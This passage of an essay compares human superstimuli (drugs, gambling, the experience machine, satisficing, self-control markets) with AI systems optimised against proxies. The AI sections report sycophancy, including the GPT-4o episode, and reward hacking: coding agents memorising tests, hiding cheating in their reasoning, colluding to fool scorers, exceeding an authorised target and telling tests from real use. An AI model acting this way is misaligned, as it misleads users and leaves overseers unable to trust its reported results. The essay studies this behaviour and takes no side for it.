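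Newer figures for cannabis are higher, partly because they count cannabis use disorder, a broader diagnosis than dependence. *The prevalence of cannabis use disorders in people who use medicinal cannabis* (Dawson, Stjepanović and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 25% of medicinal users have the disorder and cites 22% for recreational users. Cannabis has also become much stronger. THC, its main intoxicant, made up about 4% of the samples that American authorities seized in 1995 and 16% in 2022.

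Growers bred the stronger plants, and sellers have shaped other drugs too. Cigarette companies made smoke mild enough to inhale, which gets nicotine to the brain within seconds. Traffickers turned to fentanyl largely because it is about 50 times as strong as heroin and therefore much easier to smuggle. It didn't have to be more enjoyable than heroin for them to switch. About 80,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2024, and more than half of those deaths involved synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl.

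Even so, most people who use illegal drugs do not become addicted. *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders* (2026) reports that about 296 million people used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2021, and that 39.5 million of them, or 13%, had a substance use disorder.

Many dependent people would rather not be. In 2022 about two-thirds of American smokers wanted to quit and more than half tried, but fewer than one in ten succeeded. Few people would rank smoking among life's great pleasures, so it looks like another case of wanting something without liking it much.

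### Heroin in Vietnam

To study what happens when addicts leave the place where they became addicted, the sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed American soldiers who had come home from Vietnam in September 1971. Heroin in Vietnam was cheap and pure enough to smoke. About a third of the soldiers had tried it, and about a fifth had become addicted to heroin or other opiates.

Only 5% of the American servicemen who had been addicted to opiates in Vietnam became addicted again within about a year of returning, and 12% did so within three years, usually briefly, although officials had expected an epidemic at home. Nearly half used an opiate again after they returned, so most of the men who used again did not become addicted again.

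The army tested soldiers' urine before they left Vietnam and made those who failed stay until they were clean. At home heroin was expensive and weak, and users generally had to inject it. The men had also left a war and returned to families and jobs. Because these changes came together, Robins's study can't separate their effects. It does show that people can become dependent on a drug that acts directly on the reward system and still give it up after their circumstances change. Doctors had thought this was rare, partly because they knew addiction mainly from patients who had failed to quit by themselves.

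### Gambling

Gambling depends on the same reward system as drugs do, although it puts no chemical into the body. *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions* (2025) notes that dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause compulsive gambling. *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* (De la Casa-Fages and Grandas, 2011) describes other patients who take the medication itself compulsively.

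An interest in uncertain rewards probably helped hunter-gatherers. Someone who gave up after one failed hunt would have gone hungry, and a spear that narrowly missed was a sign that the next throw might hit. A near miss on a slot machine does not help predict the next spin. Yet Clark and colleagues (2009) found that near misses on a simulated slot machine increased people's desire to keep playing if they had picked the symbol themselves, even though people found near misses less pleasant than ordinary losses.

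Most people gamble a little or not at all. Tran and colleagues (2024) estimated that 46% of the world's adults had gambled in the past year and that 1.4% had a serious gambling problem. Among people who played online casino games or slots, about 16% had a serious gambling problem.

A disproportionate share of gambling revenue comes from that minority. In 2010 Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that problem gamblers provided about 40% of spending on gaming machines, with a possible range of 22% to 60%. A 2024 study for the state of Connecticut estimated that the 1.8% of adults with a gambling problem provided about half of all revenue from sports betting. In Britain, researchers from the University of Liverpool and the research institute NatCen examined almost 140,000 online accounts and found that 5% produced 86% of betting companies' revenue.

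The British figure is less extreme than it sounds, because revenue here means customers' losses minus their winnings. When some customers win, the losers' shares add up to more than 100%. Some of the heaviest losers are also rich enough to afford it. Still, a bookmaker that designed its app for the typical customer, who bets a few pounds on a big race, would earn very little. In 2020 *The Guardian* reported that one British company took 83% of its deposits from the 2% of customers in its VIP scheme, which rewards people for betting more.

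Online betting has made it much easier to find such customers and keep them playing. In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that had kept sports betting out of most states. Yeola and colleagues (2025) report that Americans bet $4.9 billion on sports in 2017 and $121 billion in 2023, 94% of it online. They also report that internet searches for help with gambling addiction rose by 23% after the ruling. Some of the increase in betting came from bets that replaced illegal, uncounted ones. But Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) compared states that legalised online betting at different times and found that bankruptcies rose by 25% to 30% within a few years.

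Many gamblers try to protect themselves from their own later choices. More than half a million people in Britain have signed up to GAMSTOP, a free service that bars them from every licensed gambling site for at least six months.

### Do people already wirehead?

Writers on AI disagree about whether any of this counts as wireheading. Some say humans wirehead more than any other animal, citing fentanyl and the billions of people who spend their evenings on television, games and social media instead of anything their ancestors would have recognised as useful. Others reserve the word for stimulating the brain's reward system directly. They note that millions of people have read about Olds's rats, and some of them could afford a surgeon and a full-time carer, yet nobody is known to have had an electrode implanted for pleasure.

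This dispute is partly about words, since the first group applies the term to anything that satisfies a desire without serving the desire's original function. The substantive question is whether people pursue reward itself or the things that reward has taught them to care about. An AI that pursued reward itself might seize control of whatever device scores its behaviour, while one that had only learned from its rewards might have no interest in the device.

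The lack of recreational brain electrodes is only weak evidence that people resist superstimuli, because brain surgery is dangerous, no reputable surgeon would implant them, and they may not even feel good. Drugs are a better test because they are easy to find and many people have heard how good they feel, yet only about 2% of Americans have ever tried heroin. One explanation is that people avoid such temptations because of the values they already have.

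Avoiding heroin doesn't prove that someone cares about anything besides pleasure. A person who wanted only as much pleasure as possible over a lifetime would also avoid it, because addicts often end up miserable and some die young. To tell the two motives apart, we would need a source of pleasure that had none of these harms.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose their experiences for the next two. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in for life. He inferred that we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not merely feel as though we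 do.

De Brigard (2010) suspected that people might prefer the life they already have. He told American students to imagine they were already in the machine, by mistake, and could leave. The share who chose to stay was 46% among students told nothing about their real lives, 87% among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and still 50% among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

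If people valued reality above everything else, nearly all of them should have left. But De Brigard's version is also biased, because leaving means losing everyone the person has ever known. Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the preference for the familiar from both options by describing a stranger who, without knowing it, had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with more enjoyable experiences in the machine. When asked which life would be best for the stranger from then on, 55% of participants chose the machine. In Nozick's original version, 84% of Weijers's participants refused it.

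Much of the usual refusal therefore seems to come from attachment to the status quo, though people may also give pleasure more weight when they choose for someone else. Fear of the apparatus may also contribute. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that people were more willing to take a pill that would give them such experiences than to enter a tank. But 45% of Weijers's participants chose the less pleasant real life for the stranger, which they would have had no reason to do if they thought only pleasure mattered.

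If such a machine arrived gradually, a person who refuses only because it is unfamiliar might accept a slightly more convincing game every year and end up in the tank, since each step would become the new status quo. Someone who values real friends would still have a reason to refuse at the last step.

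## AI systems trained on stand-ins for what people want

The companies that make chatbots can't write down a formula for a helpful answer, so they train their systems on things they can measure. For open-ended questions, that is usually which answers people prefer, and for programming, it is often whether the code passes a set of tests. These are proxies for the actual goal of a helpful answer or a working program. Researchers can choose how hard to optimise an AI system and check the results as they go, which nobody can do with human desires.

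### From ratings to a reward model

A chatbot starts as a language model that predicts the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. After that, people compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one. People are too slow to judge every answer that further training needs, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer answer *a* to answer *b*:

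P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rₐ − r_b))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a person chooses. An output that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The developers can then optimise the chatbot's answers for a high score in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, they change the chatbot to make it more likely to write high-scoring answers.

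*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A chatbot trained on those scores could get higher ones by apologising more, even when it had done nothing wrong.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, trained much smaller reward models on most of those judgements, then optimised answers for the small models' scores.

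At first the proxy score and true quality rose together. Then true quality began to fall while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found simple curves that fit the rise and fall. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised chatbot's answers have moved from the original's. True quality *R*, with the original chatbot's average set to zero, is then:

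Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's mistakes eventually pull it down. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out the effect of choosing from more answers. This example uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True quality |
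|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and choosing from 24 million would give no better result than taking the first one. Gao and colleagues found their best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both made the decline milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than guessing. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, because it started out better, but its quality peaked at about the same distance. The experiment covers only the gap between a reward model and the judgements it learned from, not any gap between those judgements and what people want.

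Rafailov and colleagues later found similar curves in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). The same formula fitted their results.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the original experiment with newer models to find out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. The best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to the square root of *K* or log *M*, whichever is smaller, where *K* is the KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons. Once *K* passes log *M*, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Taken at face value, the law implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the best achievable improvement by only about 40%.

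Many developers now use an AI judge that checks each answer against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with such a judge and had a stronger judge, not used in training, also grade it. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The researchers then ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. This reduced the decline on science questions to between 16 and 18 points.

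Optimisation can also leave a model worse than when it started. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal model whose accuracy fell by 43 percentage points during training, even as its answers came to look more like a lawyer's. They included more citations and legal jargon and grew by 86 words on average.

Developers can avoid much of this damage by stopping training early, but they need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop. In Gao's experiment, penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping early.

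### Why the type of error matters

An imperfect proxy doesn't always make heavy optimisation harmful. Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus a random error. Both follow a bell-shaped normal distribution around zero and are independent of each other. The true value has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25. The expected true value of an answer that scores *x* is then:

x × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8x

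An answer that scores 5 is worth 4 on average, and one that scores 10 is worth 8. On average, a fifth of any increase in score adds no value, but choosing the highest-scoring answer is still the best policy however many answers there are.

The result changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error has a heavy enough tail compared with the true value, the expected true value of the top scorers falls back to the average as selection gets stricter.

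The table compares the normal error above with an invented heavy-tailed error. The heavy-tailed error is never below 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/x³. The true value has the same normal distribution in both cases.

| Answers scoring above | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 0.3 |

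Fewer than one in 10²² answers has a true value above 10, while one in a thousand has a heavy-tailed error above 10. Almost every answer that scores above 10 therefore has an ordinary true value and a large error.

Kwa and colleagues also showed that penalizing a chatbot for moving away from its original behavior may not help when the errors in its scores are heavy-tailed. The chatbot could give its usual answers almost every time and, very rarely, give one that is mistakenly scored as extremely good. Its average score would be very high even though it had hardly changed and was no more useful.

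They then tested two publicly available reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked roughly normally distributed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme. Scores for random strings were harder to interpret. The errors appeared light-tailed, though the researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible texts.

Light-tailed errors should be harmless if they are independent of true value, but true value declined in Gao's experiment. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent. In an example from Gao's group, longer answers are usually better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Under heavy optimisation, the chatbot then writes answers that are bad because they are too long, and the reward model overrates them because of their length.

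An AI with approximate values might do more good the harder it optimises, or it might do no good at all. The result depends on how the errors in its values are distributed and whether they are largest for bad outcomes, which developers can only find out by measuring.

### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. AI researchers call this *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

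OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Its early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the thumbs reward probably made the problem worse. It was based on users' immediate reactions, as are the engagement scores that rank social media feeds.

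The standard tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, so the company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

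In this case, the company optimised a proxy until its product got worse. It noticed within days and reversed the change, which it could do because the flattery was obvious and the old model was still available.

### How common sycophancy is

Milder sycophancy is widespread. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and to repair it. Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged its chatbot by whether users came back would therefore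 have a reason to keep it sycophantic.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to give what the company calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that only counted agreement would not have detected this side effect.

Results also depend heavily on how researchers test for sycophancy, so a single figure for how sycophantic a model is means little without the details of the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that models respond quite differently when a user phrases the same claim as a question.

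### Where sycophancy comes from

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that AI systems trained on people's preferences learn to flatter only partly because people prefer flattering answers, which is the usual explanation.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between pairs of answers. For each collection, it calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

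The collections differed most when users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage. In Community Alignment, which gathers judgements from five countries to study differences in values, the more agreeable answer had a 2.3-point disadvantage. Developers can therefore reduce the pressure towards flattery by changing who judges the answers and what they are asked to judge.

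Bhattacharjee and colleagues found other sources of sycophancy. When they trained a small model with an AI judge told to reward qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than a model whose judge was told to play those qualities down. Showing a model a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points across 14 models. That test involved no training, so the added sycophancy came from how already trained models used personal information.

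*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined when sycophancy first appears, using three tests on three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

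The human preferences may still have had an indirect effect. Developers often train new chatbots on example answers written by existing ones, so a new model could pick up flattery from an older one that learned it from people's ratings. The models in the study were also much smaller than those behind ChatGPT. Still, if a model becomes sycophantic mainly by imitating its examples, its sycophancy is weak evidence that optimisation pushes proxies to extremes.

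### Chasing test scores

AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score without doing the task properly. Coding agents, which write and revise programs with little supervision, provide many examples because their developers usually judge them by automated tests. An agent might write a program that recognises the test questions and returns stored answers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that an AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 had detected many cases of cheating.

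How often models cheat depends on the model and the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), cheating rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without first learning from example answers. Most of these tasks had honest solutions that the leading models could find.

Cheating is much more common when a task is impossible. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6:

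| Impossible tasks | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, told not to cheat | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The more capable model cheated less and was generally better at following the instruction not to cheat. The older model cheated more on the computer tasks after being told not to. These rates are weak evidence about everyday work, because most tasks people give an AI have an honest solution.

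Even when a task can be solved, its difficulty affects whether models cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on 20 coding tasks, three times each. More of the models tended to cheat on harder tasks, which were at the limit of what they could do. The paper also tested Claude Opus 4.8 separately and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the cheating problems that users had reported in earlier ones.

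*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied larger projects, from a short data-reading program to an entire operating system. It gave coding agents one set of tests and hid another. The hidden tests only combined features that the visible ones checked separately, so a program that met the specification should have passed both. All the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" (a program that translates code) that had just memorised the test inputs.

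The gap between the two scores was smaller for more capable models, but it never disappeared. It was larger for bigger projects. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Giving agents more attempts to improve their work did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

Zhao and colleagues probably overstate the problem by treating the whole gap as reward hacking. A program can also pass simple tests and fail complicated ones because the agent tried to build it properly but did a poor job. That would also explain why weaker models have larger gaps. The memorising compiler is much clearer evidence of cheating than the average gap.

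Training can make cheating more common. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks led all four models it studied to exploit weaknesses in the tests. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the weaknesses, and forbidding the models to use them delayed and reduced the cheating but did not stop it. The models' written reasoning often hid what they were doing, and one model described its own cheating as a way to prevent cheating. In another version, the instructions never mentioned cheating, but the models had read about the test system in earlier training. All four still learned to exploit it.

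Cheating doesn't always increase with capability. Reinforcement learning can encourage it, and larger tasks provide more opportunities for it, but developers have also made some of their most capable models cheat less. OpenAI reported that on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol running without the usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

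A model that never misbehaves in its developer's own test may still misbehave elsewhere, partly because models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely do this, although so far this ability has had only a modest effect on its behaviour.

### Training pressure and a model's own choices

The experiments with reward models mostly measure what developers do to a chatbot. In best-of-n selection, an unchanged chatbot writes several answers, and an outside process picks the one with the highest score, much as biologists found the rod that gull chicks pecked most. The result can be extreme even if the chatbot isn't trying to raise its score.

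Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot, but it may only teach it a habit. A model that apologises constantly because apologies scored well in training isn't necessarily looking for new ways to apologise. To find out whether a model will pursue a score on its own, researchers have to give it an opportunity to do so after training and see what it does.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave models a series of text-based games with a deliberate loophole that let them win without playing as intended. The models remembered earlier games but received no further training between them. Three of the five models discovered the loophole, often after several games of winning and losing normally, and once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. The other two never cheated in this version of the experiment.

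METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the models in their experiment could not do. An error that a reward model makes once in a billion answers hardly matters unless the chatbot is looking for it.

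Even so, most of these tests have a maximum score. A program can't pass more than 100% of its tests, and a player can't do better than win every game. Cheating shows that some models will take a shortcut to a score, but not that they would keep going if the score had no limit. If a model's only goal is to pass, it might need few resources to achieve that.

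## Why most people stop short of the extreme

People usually stop using a product well before it has given them all it could, even though they always have something else to want. By contrast, a coding agent whose only goal is to pass its tests has nothing left to do once it has passed them. People's reasons for stopping matter because an AI might share only some of them.

| Proxy | Who optimises | Typical user | Heaviest users | What people say they want |
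|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste and fullness | Food companies | American men weigh 20% more than in 1960 | 9.4% of US adults are severely obese | About half of US adults would like to lose weight |
| Sexual arousal | Film-makers and websites | 15 minutes of pornography about once a month | Just over two hours a week, among the 3% at risk | About half of those at risk see no serious problem |
| Sex without conception | Makers of contraceptives | Sex twice a month (British adults under 45) | No good figures | Half of British women and almost two-thirds of men would like more sex |
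| Approval and gossip | Ranking algorithms | 2 hours 20 minutes of social media a day | American teenagers average 4.8 hours | 45% of American teenagers say they spend too much time on it |
| Uncertain rewards | Betting companies | 46% of adults gamble at least once a year | 1.4% have a serious problem | Over half a million Britons have barred themselves |
| The brain's reward signal (nicotine) | Cigarette companies | Most people who try a cigarette smoke daily for a while | Two-thirds of smokers become dependent | Two-thirds of American smokers want to quit |

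Cigarettes are the exception, because they addict the typical user. Many people would have more sex if they could, so the figure for sex isn't evidence of restraint. In the other cases the typical user stops early, but the table can't show why.

### Simon's stopping rule

The American economist Herbert Simon gave the best-known explanation in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists had assumed that people rank every possible outcome on one scale and choose the option with the best outcome. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that anyone does this when a choice is at all complicated. He suggested that people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, consider options one at a time and take the first one with a satisfactory outcome. A year later he called this satisficing.

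His example is a man selling a house who will accept any offer of at least $15,000. Suppose, with invented odds, that one offer arrives each day, that it is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and that he must accept whatever comes on the last day. Simon proved that a seller who wants the highest average price should accept an offer only if it beats what he can expect from waiting. On the last day he can expect $15,000, so the day before he should accept anything above that. Half the time he gets such an offer, worth $17,500 on average, and otherwise he waits:

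0.5 × $17,500 + 0.5 × $15,000 = $16,250

With three days left, he should therefore hold out for $16,250, and the same reasoning gives his minimum for each earlier day. A satisficer keeps the same $15,000 minimum until the last day.

| Offers still to come | Maximiser's average price | Satisficer's average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | $16,250 | $16,250 |
| 3 | $16,953 | $16,875 |
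| 10 | $18,611 | $17,495 |

Satisficing, or taking the first good offer, costs him only $78 when there are three offers to come, and he doesn't need to know the odds to do it. People lose more this way when they have more options, and with ten offers to come his loss rises to $1,116.

However, Simon thought that a satisficer's *aspiration level*, the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Someone surrounded by excellent options may therefore become very hard to please. Satisficing also concerns how long people search, not how much they consume, so a diner who chooses the first dessert that looks nice can still eat three of them.

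### Other reasons to stop

Suppose a woman eats three chocolates from a box of twenty and closes the lid. She may have satisficed when she bought the box, by taking the first one that looked good, but she could have stopped eating for at least five other reasons. She may no longer want chocolate. She may still want some but prefer to save her appetite for dinner. She may badly want a fourth and be resisting. She may need the box to last until payday. Or the chocolates may be mediocre, and she would have kept eating better ones.

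All six explanations predict a closed box, but they make different predictions about what happens when her circumstances change. A *commitment device* is anything that lets people restrict their own later choices, such as a lock on the cupboard.

| Why people stop | If the price falls | If variety rises | If someone offers a commitment device |
|---|---|---|---|
| They satisfice | Little change unless standards rise | Little change unless standards rise | No interest |
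| The desire fills up | No change once they can afford their fill | They consume more if each kind fills up separately | No interest |
| Other desires compete | They consume somewhat more | They consume somewhat more | Little interest |
| They control themselves | They consume more and regret it | They consume more and regret it | They accept it and consume less |
| Money, time or law limits them | They consume much more if money was the limit | Little change | No interest |
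| No stronger product exists yet | Little change | Consumption jumps if the right product appears | Interest begins after the jump |

Price affects how much people drink. Finland cut its alcohol taxes by about a third in March 2004, and cheap alcohol from Estonia became easier to bring in that spring. Drinking rose by about 10%. Herttua and colleagues (2008) found that alcohol-related deaths rose by 16% among men and 31% among women. Price had therefore been limiting how much some Finns drank, including some of the heaviest drinkers, but most people didn't want to drink much more than they already did. Price explains even less about why people limit their use of pornography, since so much of it is already free.

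Lotteries can show what people do when they can suddenly afford more of everything. *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits in Swedish Lottery Players* (Östling, Cesarini and Lindqvist, 2020) surveyed 3,344 people 5 to 22 years after a draw, comparing players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Larger prizes made no detectable difference to smoking, drinking or diet, and the data rule out all but very small effects per $100,000 won. *Is owning your home good for your health* describes an earlier British study in which people who won more smoked more and drank more socially. Most of the British wins were small, so the Swedish study is the better test of the effect of wealth. But nearly all the Swedes could already afford cigarettes and sweets, so the study provides little evidence about habits that are expensive.

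Rolls and colleagues (1981) found that people ate about a third more when their sandwiches had four different fillings than when all had the same one. Men's arousal also fades less when the erotic pictures they see keep changing. People do become sated, but partly with a particular flavour or picture, so a seller can renew their desire by changing the product. Still, eating a third more is far from eating without limit. In Hall's trial on the hospital ward, people were offered a great variety of free food and left more than two-fifths of it.

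The experiment that paid people to spend less time on social media and browsing provides evidence for competing desires. The hourly payment was only about a third of the American minimum wage, yet people gave up more than a third of their use, so a good part of that time can't have been worth much to them. People who received only a tool for limiting their apps also cut their use, though by less, which points to imperfect self-control as well.

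Few people accept stricter commitment devices. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not. Some of those who declined may have been content to smoke, while others may have thought they could quit without help, or expected to fail and lose their money.

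The hardest explanation to test is that people stop only because nobody has yet made a strong enough product. A comment below *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* claims that wherever distilled liquor arrived, several generations of serious abuse followed before people partly adapted. London's gin craze in the early eighteenth century fits this claim, and so does the cigarette, which addicted people far more reliably than the pipe had. A survey taken before either product spread would have overestimated people's restraint.

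### Buying self-control

People who know they have weak self-control should be willing to pay for help. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that someone who finds candy machines too tempting can choose to work where there are none. The commenter added that, in economists' models, such options repeatedly turn out to be good enough unless people underestimate their self-control problems. A sceptic answered that supermarkets put candy beside the checkout, where customers can't avoid it. A third commenter replied that, in theory, a rival supermarket could attract those customers by hiding its candy.

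Between 2013 and 2017, several British supermarket chains did roughly that by removing sweets and crisps from their checkouts or restricting them there. Ejlerskov and colleagues (2018) found that purchases of small packets to take home then fell by about 17%. The chains were also under public pressure, so they may not have acted only to meet customers' demand for self-control.

Kőszegi (2005), in *On the feasibility of market solutions to self-control problems*, worked out when a market would sell self-control. In his model, people planning ahead count the full future harm *h* of a product, discounted by a factor δ for the delay. When the time comes to consume it, they multiply that harm by a further factor β, which is less than 1. The price increase that would make them consume only as much as they had planned is the part of the harm they ignore:

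τ = (1 − β)δh

For example, if a pack of cigarettes does $10 of future harm after discounting and a smoker counts only 70% of it when buying, the price should be $3 higher. Kőszegi's own estimates for a pack ranged from about $3 for a mild self-control problem to $12.

A company can provide the same incentive through a contract. For example, a gym can charge a large membership fee and little for each visit, so members have less reason to stay at home. This helps people who know they are lazy. It also attracts and helps people who wrongly expect to come every day.

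Harmful products are different because rival sellers can undo a contract meant to help buyers control themselves. A restaurant could sell a dieter a contract that makes its hamburgers expensive, but the dieter could still buy a hamburger next door at the normal price. The commenter's exception was therefore too narrow, because people who know exactly how much self-control they need may still be unable to buy it.

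Overconfidence about self-control leads people to consume more when companies can offer complicated prices. A company can sell a sensible plan with an option to pay a penalty and consume more. Customers who underestimate their weakness even slightly expect never to use the option, but then do. In Kőszegi's model, they end up consuming as much as if they had signed no contract. *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) found that the most profitable contract for people who don't foresee their addiction prices the first units below cost and later ones at a markup.

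People do overestimate their self-control. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) found that American gym members on a monthly contract paid over $17 a visit on average, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $10 a visit. Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Futile Attempts at Self-Control* shows that understanding one's weakness better can also leave a person worse off. A smoker who knows enough to try to quit, but not enough to succeed, may suffer withdrawal and then start again.

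People also get a lot of help with self-control that they didn't ask for. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) points out that schools and employers push people to work in ways they would struggle to manage alone, but seldom advertise this as a benefit. Few people buy commitment devices, but they may still need the deadlines and bosses they already have.

### Who drinks the alcohol

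Surveys of drinking show that a claim about "most people" can leave out a lot. *Distribution of alcohol use in Australia* (Cook, Mojica-Perez and Callinan, 2022) ranked 18,410 Australians aged 14 and over by how much they said they drank in 2019.

| Australians, from lightest to heaviest drinkers | Standard drinks a day | Share of all alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest 50% | 0.05 | 2% |
| Next 40% | 1.2 | 44% |
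| Next 5% | 3.9 | 18% |
| Heaviest 5% | 7.8 | 36% |

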